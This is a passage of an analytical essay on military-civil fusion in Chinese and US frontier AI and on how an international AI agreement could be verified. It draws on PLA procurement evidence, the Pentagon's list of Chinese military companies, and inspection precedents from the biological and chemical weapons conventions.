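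Reuters could not establish whether all the products it read about existed, and a patent may describe something that is not in use. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, but Reuters could not verify this. It also could not verify all the tenders in Cheung and Lau's study, or Cheung's statement that the PLA was turning to contractors who used only Chinese hardware. Reuters had also received that study before publication. The Reuters, Jamestown and CSET studies all rely partly on PLA procurement notices, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate kinds of evidence would be.

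The PLA has since asked for a wider choice of models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a November 2026 investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees found an October 2024 notice for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. In May 2026 the PLA invited comments on a project that would use DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models to write software and build AI agents. All four had to run on an internal network with no internet connection.

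The PLA can use a model on an isolated network without the developer knowing. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and a request for a model does not show that its developer agreed to help. The PLA and China's defence industry have very likely also built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI, according to *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the American security company Recorded Future. This does not show that Meta works for the PLA, and the same caution should apply to Moonshot.

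### Whether the laboratories work for the army themselves

A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The statement gave no details. Washington also came close to adding DeepSeek to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with China (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*). DeepSeek's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that officials doubted its military role.

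More is public about Zhipu, which is already on the Entity List. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

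Seyfferth (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, writes that four Zhipu founders once worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This link is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that Zhipu has built a system for the PLA.

The public evidence about individual developers is uneven:

| Developer | PLA requests for its models | Signs of direct work for the PLA |
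|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Many | US officials assert it but have published no details |
| Alibaba | Several | The Pentagon lists it as a military company; Alibaba denies any military ties |
| Moonshot AI | At least one | Nothing comparable is public |
| Zhipu | At least one | House committees report visits by people linked to a PLA cyber unit |
| iFlytek | At least one | A closely linked company won 20 AI contracts |

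This evidence suggests that the PLA wants to use models from all five companies and that contractors are adapting at least DeepSeek's. Only iFlytek has documented military AI contracts close to the company itself. The others may have contracts that outsiders haven't seen, so the gaps in the table should make observers less confident, not reassure them.

### Whether they share chips and data centres

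McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Most of those they reviewed were for chips that the PLA would install on its own premises, which keeps military computing in military buildings. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls, to do research with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

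A few requests were for time on outside suppliers' computers. In July 2024 a PLA unit requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core hour is one processor core working for an hour, so the request equals roughly 1,140 cores running for a year. That is a modest amount, and the request does not show who supplied it, if anyone did.

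Universities are another possible route. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates security threats, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in just over six months, for about $1.7 million. C4ADS argues that such purchases can hide military ties, but most of the ties in its published examples are indirect. For instance, Shanghai Maritime University sought chips to control a container terminal remotely, and has separately supplied a ship-design institute of a state-owned defence company.

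Patent applications give a little more evidence of military use. Reuters found 35 that mentioned Nvidia A100 chips, filed by the PLA's defence technology university and seven universities with a history of defence research. It could not tell whether these institutions had obtained the chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. Nvidia told Reuters that small quantities of old chips gave China no new capability.

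The House committees also say that leading Chinese AI developers receive subsidised computing, along with money from state funds and state-owned shareholders. This support ties the developers to the state, but not necessarily to the military. None of this evidence shows that the PLA uses the clusters where DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot train their best models. Researchers have not documented a data centre that runs PLA work at night, but the arrangement is plausible and a verification scheme should allow for it.

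### What Chinese law can require

Chinese law lets the state demand cooperation that it does not now get from the market. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 allows intelligence bodies, including military ones, to request the help they need. A laboratory that received such a request could not safely tell its customers or a foreign auditor about it.

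The law concerns intelligence, so it is a less obvious basis for ordering a company to train a model for drones. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further by letting the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it orders mobilisation. Owners must comply, though they can receive compensation. Since 2021 the National Defence Law has allowed mobilisation for threats to China's "development interests", in addition to threats to its sovereignty or security. A data centre that inspectors found to be entirely civilian could therefore become a military one in a crisis.

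The procurement studies mostly show the PLA advertising for suppliers and paying them. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that had bid for at least one AI contract. Registered military suppliers can get subsidies, a better reputation and access to contracts with higher profit margins. Many companies seem to want the work, so the state may seldom need to force them to do it.

### The American list of Chinese military companies

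On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies. The list grew to 188 organisations from about 130 the year before (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding Chinese military*). Congress required the Pentagon to start the list in 2021. The United States now says that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's biggest AI companies, aid the Chinese military (The Straits Times, 2026, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military*).

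The Pentagon can list a company that has no PLA contract, because the criteria cover companies that contribute to China's defence industrial base as well as those that the armed forces control. Listing imposes no formal sanctions, but it bars the company from Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, will also restrict Pentagon purchases of its products through third parties.

Alibaba said it was neither a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy". Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless". The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to target Chinese companies. Both companies could be expected to deny military work whether or not they did it, and under Chinese law they could not freely disclose any help they gave an intelligence agency.

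Some of the companies have done well in American courts. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, report that in August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case of DJI, the drone maker. The appeals court saw merit in DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support the finding that it contributed to China's defence industry. Another court blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company. In October a judge stopped the government from denying Pentagon contracts to firms because they shared lobbyists with Alibaba, but Alibaba remains on the list while it challenges its listing.

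The rulings suggest that the public part of the Pentagon's case can be weak, though they do not prove that these companies have no military ties. A foreign government would therefore have reason to hesitate before treating the list as proof that a laboratory works for the PLA.

### American laboratories and the Pentagon

DeepSeek's main American competitors have publicly documented direct relationships with the US military, while a direct relationship between DeepSeek and the Chinese military is hard to establish. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military operations and administration. In July it announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that first offered Pentagon staff a version of Google's Gemini and later added models from other developers.

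Together the four contracts could be worth $800 million, more than the $535.5 million in all the priced PLA notices that McFaul and colleagues collected. The comparison is loose because the $800 million is a ceiling on spending and the Chinese figure omits classified work. Still, if direct military contracts are the test of fusion, the clearer cases are in the United States.

The American armed forces also share computing suppliers with civilians. A set of 2022 contracts worth up to $9 billion lets them buy cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies generally keep classified work in separate data centres, which would make it easier to tell a monitor which buildings were military. The monitor would still need access to those buildings or another way to account for their chips.

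The American government can also compel companies to work for it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Pentagon officials threatened to use the act in their 2026 dispute with Anthropic, though it is much less clear that it could force a company to change how its model behaves. Some American surveillance orders also require secrecy, so companies cannot always disclose what they do for the government.

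However, that dispute showed that an American laboratory can publicly refuse the military and go to court. Its employees can also object without assuming that the ruling party will punish the company. Chinese companies have used American courts against the Pentagon, but it is hard to imagine one suing the PLA in Beijing. These differences make it easier for outsiders to learn when an American laboratory's relationship with the military changes.

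They are less useful for finding out what the military does with a model once it has one. A Chinese analyst can learn from the Pentagon's announcements that OpenAI works for it. An American analyst can't establish as much about DeepSeek from public records. Neither can see which models the other country's armed forces run on classified networks, or whether those versions have the public ones' safeguards.

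## Why mixed civilian and military use makes arms control harder

An inspector with access to the PLA's and the Pentagon's classified networks could find out which AI models each runs, but would also see a lot of other information on those networks.

Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off. In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to build weapons against the weaknesses it has seen, than to keep the deal.

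If inspections showed only whether a state was complying, the model implies that the two sides could always find an acceptable level, however tempting it was to cheat. A cheater that the other side caught at once would get nothing that it could not have had without a deal. (In the earlier example, a gain of 120 defeated even certain detection because the value of the deal stayed at 10. In the full model, both depend on what would happen without a deal.)

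### A toy calculation

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses 70 if the other side catches it. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

70*p* ≥ 30(1 − *p*)

so detection has to reach a probability of at least 0.3, or 30 per cent.

The monitoring that achieves this must also harm the inspected state less, by exposing its secrets, than the deal benefits it. Suppose that benefit is 20. The rival's satellites and spies provide some detection with or without a deal, and inspections have to provide the rest. Each extra 5 percentage points of detection from inspections exposes some of the inspected state's secrets.

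| Civilian and military sectors | Detection without inspections | Needed from inspections | Secrets lost per 5 points | Total cost | Worth it for a deal worth 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 15% | 15 points | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Harder to tell apart from outside | 5% | 25 points | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| More military secrets in civilian buildings | 15% | 15 points | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Both | 5% | 25 points | 5 | 25 | No |

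When an army works in an ordinary commercial data centre, a rival learns less by watching from outside and more by visiting. Fusion tends to cause both changes, and the deal survives either one alone but not the two together. If fusion also raised the gain from cheating to 70, the chance of detection would have to reach 50 per cent.

The table treats the harm from lost secrets as fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm depends on what the rival could do with those secrets, so the same inspection is more dangerous to a government that expects an attack or a coup. Iraq, for example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. To be sure the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to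 overthrow him at the time, and senior American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt.

### What fusion changes

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states. In one, the press is free and inspectors would visit sites run by civilian firms with no part in national security. In the other, the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. Inspections are riskier for the second state because they would tell outsiders more that they don't already know.

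Fusion moves a Chinese data centre some way towards the second case. American data centres start nearer the first, but the Pentagon's use of commercial cloud companies moves some of them in the same direction. In the procurement records, the PLA mostly sought chips for its own premises, so the shift in China may not have gone far. If the PLA does not use the leading laboratories' training clusters, those clusters are closer to the top row of the table than the fusion policy implies. But a foreign government could not rule out PLA use without the inspections that China would be wary of allowing.

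Aircraft factories raised a similar problem between the world wars, because a factory that made commercial planes could soon make bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because states could not verify where civilian industry ended and military industry began. Yet Allied inspectors in defeated Germany could tell civil from military aviation, and Britain and France thought the inspections had worked. Germany had to accept these inspections, but Britain and the United States would not accept anything comparable at home.

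### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off also varies with the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have limited warships, aircraft and rockets. It uses two factors, distinguishability and integration, to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others.

Distinguishability depends on how much the military and civilian versions of a technology differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how fast someone could convert one into the other. The harder it is to tell the versions apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Inspecting them is riskier because other weapons rely on similar equipment or are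 kept near it.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology, hypersonic vehicles |
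| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | 16 | Ships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". The only agreement in that category, the ban on biological weapons, has no verification system. Where uses were easy to tell apart but integration was high, states managed the risk by relying on their own intelligence or by restricting where and when inspectors could go. Victors imposed three of those sixteen agreements on countries they had defeated.

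Space technology illustrates the problem because its civilian and military uses became harder to separate while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over it. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit had no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces relied on satellites for much of their work. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

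### Testing the study

Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate support in one and neutral evidence in five. They developed the theory, assigned the codes and graded the results themselves, and the codes require judgement. When a technology scores high on one attribute and low on another, they decide which matters more.

Their placement of chemical technology looks doubtful. They code both chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 as having few military uses and many civilian ones, which are hard to tell apart. But they put biology in the dead zone, where verification failed, and chemistry among the technologies with low integration, where inspections succeeded. Their reason is that chemistry has a narrow military role, but so do biological weapons. They also count airships as highly integrated, though airships have the same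 mix of few military and many civilian uses. If chemistry counted as highly integrated too, the dead zone would contain an agreement with intrusive inspections.

The dead zone also contains few cases. States discussed limits on cyber weapons, drones and later space weapons without agreeing. For motor vehicles, the table records only that there was no agreement, which might mean there was little interest in one. Vaynman and Volpe count the motor vehicle case as strong support for their theory, but they count the same outcome for hypersonic vehicles and early firearms as neutral.

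Vaynman and Volpe's account of rockets also differs from Coe and Vaynman's, although Vaynman co-wrote both. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later agreement. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but say that missiles had also become easier to tell from space rockets once armies moved them into underground silos. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

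The study isolates technology by holding other factors equal, including the balance of power, domestic politics and the quality of monitoring. It therefore cannot show how much technology matters compared with them. It also codes each technology once for all countries, so it does not measure what a national policy like fusion adds.

AI is not among the 24 technologies. The study leaves out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons, and both exclusions would probably apply to AI. Vaynman and Volpe predict from their theory that AI will fall into the dead zone, because the signs of military use lie deep in the software and AI will spread through both the civilian and military sectors. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly rates AI's civilian and military uses "inseparable", but the rating is its author's own qualitative assessment.

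### Where frontier AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast concerns military applications of AI, and an agreement could cover something else. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies the idea of distinguishability to each stage of making and using a general-purpose model. Hickey, who was at OpenAI, reaches quite different ratings at different stages:

| Stage | What a rule might cover | How easily observers can tell military from civilian |
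|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compute | Low to medium |
| Inputs | Training data | Low |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| Capabilities | What the trained model can do | Falls as models become more general |
| Uses | Military hardware | High |
| Uses | Software | Medium |
| Deployment | The versions in civilian and military service | Higher if the versions are specialised |

Compute is the easiest input to monitor because training a frontier model takes a great deal of power and cooling, which satellites and other sensors can detect. It is harder to tell what the compute is used for, since the same chips can model the climate or simulate a battle. Hickey expected most military systems to use older chips, which would have helped observers, but the PLA's requests for Nvidia H100s weaken that expectation.

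A trained model is much harder to classify as civilian or military. Its files are fairly small, and an army can cheaply adapt a civilian model by training it further on military data. The high rating for hardware does not solve this, because it applies to the missile or aircraft, not the model. Hickey acknowledges that an inspector could hardly confirm which model a weapon runs or stop its owner from changing the software later.

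Hickey also suggests comparing gains in civilian capability with the military gains they produce. If the two rise almost equally, a rival has to treat every civilian advance as a military one. In 2024, Hickey thought only a small share of civilian progress was reaching armed forces. Fusion is meant to increase that share, as are the Pentagon's purchases from OpenAI and Google.

Some rules don't require telling civilian and military uses apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could have checked such a ban, but it would have harmed the civilian economy too much. A FLOP threshold likewise covers every large training run, whoever the customer is, but at a lower economic cost.

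Other proposals also depend on choosing the right things to restrict. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. States at the time restricted particular weapons, such as exploding bullets, but did not restrict chemistry or engines. Lamberth and Scharre think states could likewise prohibit some uses of AI. They suggest checking compliance through inspections, limits on visible features such as a weapon's size, or controls on computing hardware. Limits on visible features would require states to disclose the least, but checking them would reveal little about the model inside the weapon.

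*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but is optimistic about a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a project would need the very largest data centres, and superintelligence does not yet exist, so it is not part of any country's economy or army. States could reduce the exposure by keeping those data centres away from the computers that run military AI. The paper concedes that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could undo this advantage. Companies also train their ordinary commercial models in the largest data centres, so size shows that a project is at the frontier but not what it is for.

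Frontier AI's place in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme therefore depends on what a rule limits. A rule about how armies use models belongs in or near the dead zone. A limit on large training runs has better prospects, because the data centers are few and visible and the limit can apply regardless of the customer. It is still harder to check than the interwar limits on battleships. Daley likewise places frontier compute between missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same vessel might produce beer, vaccines or a weapon.

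For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead of capabilities. States would then watch for harmful acts and leave development alone, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

### How better monitoring can shrink the room for agreement

Satellites, sensors and automated analysis can reveal activity without on-site inspectors. But Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, cautions that technologies that improve monitoring do not always make arms control easier. Daley goes further, arguing that with AI, better monitoring can make agreement less likely.

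Even if a data centre releases only short signed summaries of how it has used its chips, a rival's AI system might infer from a long series of them how often a laboratory runs experiments. By combining the summaries with satellite images, hiring records and chip deliveries, the rival might learn when the next model is due. The host also has to worry about what a future AI system could extract from the records the rival has stored.

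According to Daley, these fears can reinforce themselves. The host hands over less data, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Officials and politicians who have to approve the agreement cite this uncertainty and ask for a higher standard of proof. That standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of espionage. Some of the demands will expose real flaws, such as a threshold that more efficient training has made obsolete. Others will come from opponents who want the agreement to fail.

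In the toy calculation, the host loses secrets worth 9 to inspections when the civilian and military sectors are separate. If better analysis halved the number of inspections needed but made each one five times as revealing, that loss would rise to 22.5, and a deal worth 20 would fail even though monitoring had improved.

On Coe and Vaynman's account, satellites helped make the missile limits of the 1970s possible, so better monitoring does not always hurt arms control. Daley's argument applies mainly to information that a state hands over because of an agreement, whereas satellites photograph a country whether or not it signs one. AI could also help states learn more on their own. Hickey points out that models can combine data from many kinds of sensor, so a cheater would have to fool all of them at once. Whether AI helps or hurts arms control would depend on which kind of monitoring it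 improves more. Daley's evidence for the cycle comes from earlier nuclear negotiations, and there is no AI agreement yet on which to test it.

### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's proposed answer is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, so that the host does not have to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. The host should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before relying on the system, the two sides would test how much information it leaked when someone asked many questions or combined the answers with other data.

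The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. Later, Coe and Vaynman report, it devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The sensor worked on a physical object with known features, whereas a training run has no equally obvious feature to measure.

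*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs in a sealed part of a computer, examines private software and answers questions about it without revealing the code. The system limits the number of questions, and the paper calculates that a hostile user could extract about 80 bits of information per session, equivalent to the answers to 80 yes-or-no questions. That is very little of a large program, but 80 well-chosen answers about a military data centre could be valuable, and a treaty would need many sessions. The paper concerns audits by regulators and investors, who are much weaker adversaries than a state. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility that guarantees built into chips could ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy for states.

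States could instead give verification to a third party that reported only whether each side was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and they have reason to be cautious, because the CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley does not think this shows that filtering would work across a whole agreement. He expects any design to leak some information, and no filter can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. Fusion makes the engineering even harder, because the more military work a data centre does, the more the filter has to hide and the more a rival would gain by breaking it.

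## What nuclear, chemical and biological agreements show

Governments have been trying since the 1950s to verify commitments about technology with both civilian and military uses, first in nuclear energy and later in biology and chemistry. Some agreements list military sites separately and open the rest to inspectors. Others open every site in principle but protect secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors can see.

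In the best-documented failure, a civilian organisation secretly worked for an army. American critics of military-civil fusion fear the same of Chinese laboratories.

### A civilian front for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it while starting a larger weapons programme. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), a secret government edict in 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Soviet civilian industry already used microbes on a large scale to make medicines and food supplements, so Biopreparat could pass for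 part of that industry while reporting to a directorate of the defence ministry.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes a network of about forty sites, with the staff split roughly evenly between work on new weapons and work on cures. A visitor could therefore have found real medical research there.

An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but their leaders confronted Moscow only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director in Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989. Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits the two sides made to each other's laboratories, describes what followed in *Verification Yearbook 2002* (Kelly 2002).

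American and British teams visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The two sides had spent so long negotiating the terms that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

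In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit any non-military biological site at any time. The teams visited four sites in 1993 and 1994, three of them for the first time. At those three, they found features such as large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for weapon-filling lines.

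The teams also had trouble establishing where a site ended. Two of the plants shared their locations with other suspect organisations, and the Russians insisted on legal boundaries instead of physical ones. They would let the visitors go next door only if they gave up a site elsewhere. An army and a company that share a data centre could also insist on legal boundaries. If an AI agreement defined a site by its legal owner, PLA servers in the next hall might count as a separate site. To avoid this, negotiators could define sites by their buildings, power supply and network connections.

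Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to inspectors. According to Kelly, Biopreparat was only at the edge of the programme and supplied expertise and "an external veneer of respectability". The 1992 agreement gave inspectors access to the civilian sites but left access to the military sites to later talks, which failed. The process ended in 1996, when a letter from the Russian foreign minister went unanswered. Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia again denied that the programme had ever been offensive.

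The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, and Russia dismantled some equipment at Obolensk, though Kelly is not sure the visits were the only reason. But the teams depended on defectors to know where to look and what to disbelieve. A second defector, Biopreparat's former deputy director, had accompanied the early visits on the Soviet side and later confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the visiting teams. This strongly supports the researchers who want AI verification to include whistleblowers and interviews.

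The Soviet Union had suspicions too. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that it was continuing. Zilinskas thinks the general in charge of the Soviet programme probably argued that the Americans had merely moved the work to private companies and universities. In 1972 Soviet officials toured a former weapons laboratory that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial.

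Zilinskas believes that senior Soviet intelligence officials knew the programme had ended, so better evidence might not have changed the decision, though it could have made the false story harder to maintain. The Pentagon now buys AI from private laboratories, so a Chinese official who wanted to discount an American promise could make the same argument with more evidence.

### The biological inspections that never began

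In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts whether verification was possible. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) traces what followed. The experts evaluated 21 measures and reported in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the convention, although some of the technology had shortcomings. Negotiators then met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Their final draft had more than a thousand pairs of square brackets around disputed wording, so the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, wrote a compromise text.

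The United States rejected the proposed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they changed too often for anyone to keep an accurate list. He said the US government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information, and would endanger trade secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons.

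Mahley argued that no level of inspection in biology offered an acceptable trade-off between transparency and security, because light inspections would miss violations and intrusive ones would expose secrets and still miss violations.

Companies had their own objections, partly because of the visits in the 1990s. Russian inspectors visited two Pfizer sites in 1994 in return for allowing access to Russian sites. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to persuade it to let them in. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but he counts its reaction among the causes of the American rejection seven years later. Evans Medical in Liverpool also received a Russian team in 1994. It had government advisers on hand, handled the requests for access comfortably, and showed that it was doing nothing forbidden.

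AI laboratories guard commercial secrets at least as closely as drug companies do. If the first trial inspection of an American laboratory goes badly, the laboratory could become a powerful opponent of the next treaty.

Scholars still disagree about the US rejection of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) protocol. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called it "a huge mistake". Supporters argued that the protocol only had to increase a violator's risk of discovery, and that the United States had judged it against an impossible standard. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that other countries' aims would have deadlocked the talks anyway. Revill and colleagues report that other major powers shared the American concerns to some extent, so the United States probably does not deserve all the blame.

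The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that compliance and verification were among seven subjects a working group was considering in August 2026, when delegates had five days of negotiation left to complete their recommendations.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

States have done much better with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans them and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Companies that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals must declare them. Many factories that make other organic chemicals must also file declarations and accept inspections, because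 their equipment could be used to make chemicals for weapons.

The UK government (2016) tells companies that a routine inspection is essentially a check that a site's declaration is accurate and its activities are consistent with the convention. According to guidance from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, the company has up to three hours at the start of a visit to brief the inspectors on the plant and its rules for access and confidentiality. The inspectors can then go round the site, ask questions and read relevant records, within the limits of their mandate.

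By June 2014 the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society. Its inspectors had visited more than 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. Companies with trade secrets have admitted international inspectors, which weakens the claim that commercial confidentiality makes inspection impossible.

The United States was late to declare its industrial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so inspectors could not visit American commercial sites, and European countries hosted close to 60 per cent of industry inspections in 1998, the Acronym Institute reports. The Europeans protested. Under an AI agreement, China could likewise object if its data centres were open to inspectors while American ones stayed closed because Congress had not yet passed the necessary law.

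Mahley's statement explains why he thought inspection could work for chemistry but not for biology. Only a limited number of factories can economically produce the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Finding an undeclared factory of this kind gives inspectors a reason to be suspicious. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do some weapons work. The OPCW took about 17 years to reach its first 2,000 industrial sites. At that pace, visiting 20,000 biological sites would take about 170 years.

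Few organisations can afford the data centre needed to train a frontier model, so training is more like making chemicals in this respect. Thousands of organisations can use a finished model with ordinary equipment, which is more like biology.

Inspections are only part of the reason the chemical convention has done well. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) argues that states are most willing to give up weapons that are horrible but not especially effective, and that chemical weapons fit this description for most countries. Frontier AI promises far greater military advantages, so governments would have more reason to cheat on an AI agreement even if the inspections were equally good.

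### Challenge inspections and Syria

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only sites that a state has declared. To cover undeclared sites, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an inspection can begin within twelve hours of notification and that the accused state cannot refuse it.

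Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Inspectors can still look for nerve gas when the computers are logged off, but in a data centre they would need to examine the computers themselves.

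No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention seems ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violating the convention for years without requesting one. Governments may worry that an inspection will find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state, or that they will have to reveal how they became suspicious. Daley thinks an AI agreement needs a rapid challenge process. Judging by the chemical convention, it should also include smaller steps that governments would be less reluctant to use.

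Syria shows how much a state can hide after it lets inspectors in. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up its declared stockpile for destruction under international supervision. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons, and member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention.

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have been more open. According to a briefing recorded in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), inspectors learned in 2025 that Syria may have been required to declare at least two of the sites they had visited. Further visits were on hold at the time of the briefing because of fighting in the region. The OPCW issued its 157th progress report on Syria in October 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW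 institutional documents*.

Inspectors could verify the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria declared, but more than a decade later they were still trying to establish whether its declaration was complete. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if inspectors could only visit the data centres on a state's own list.

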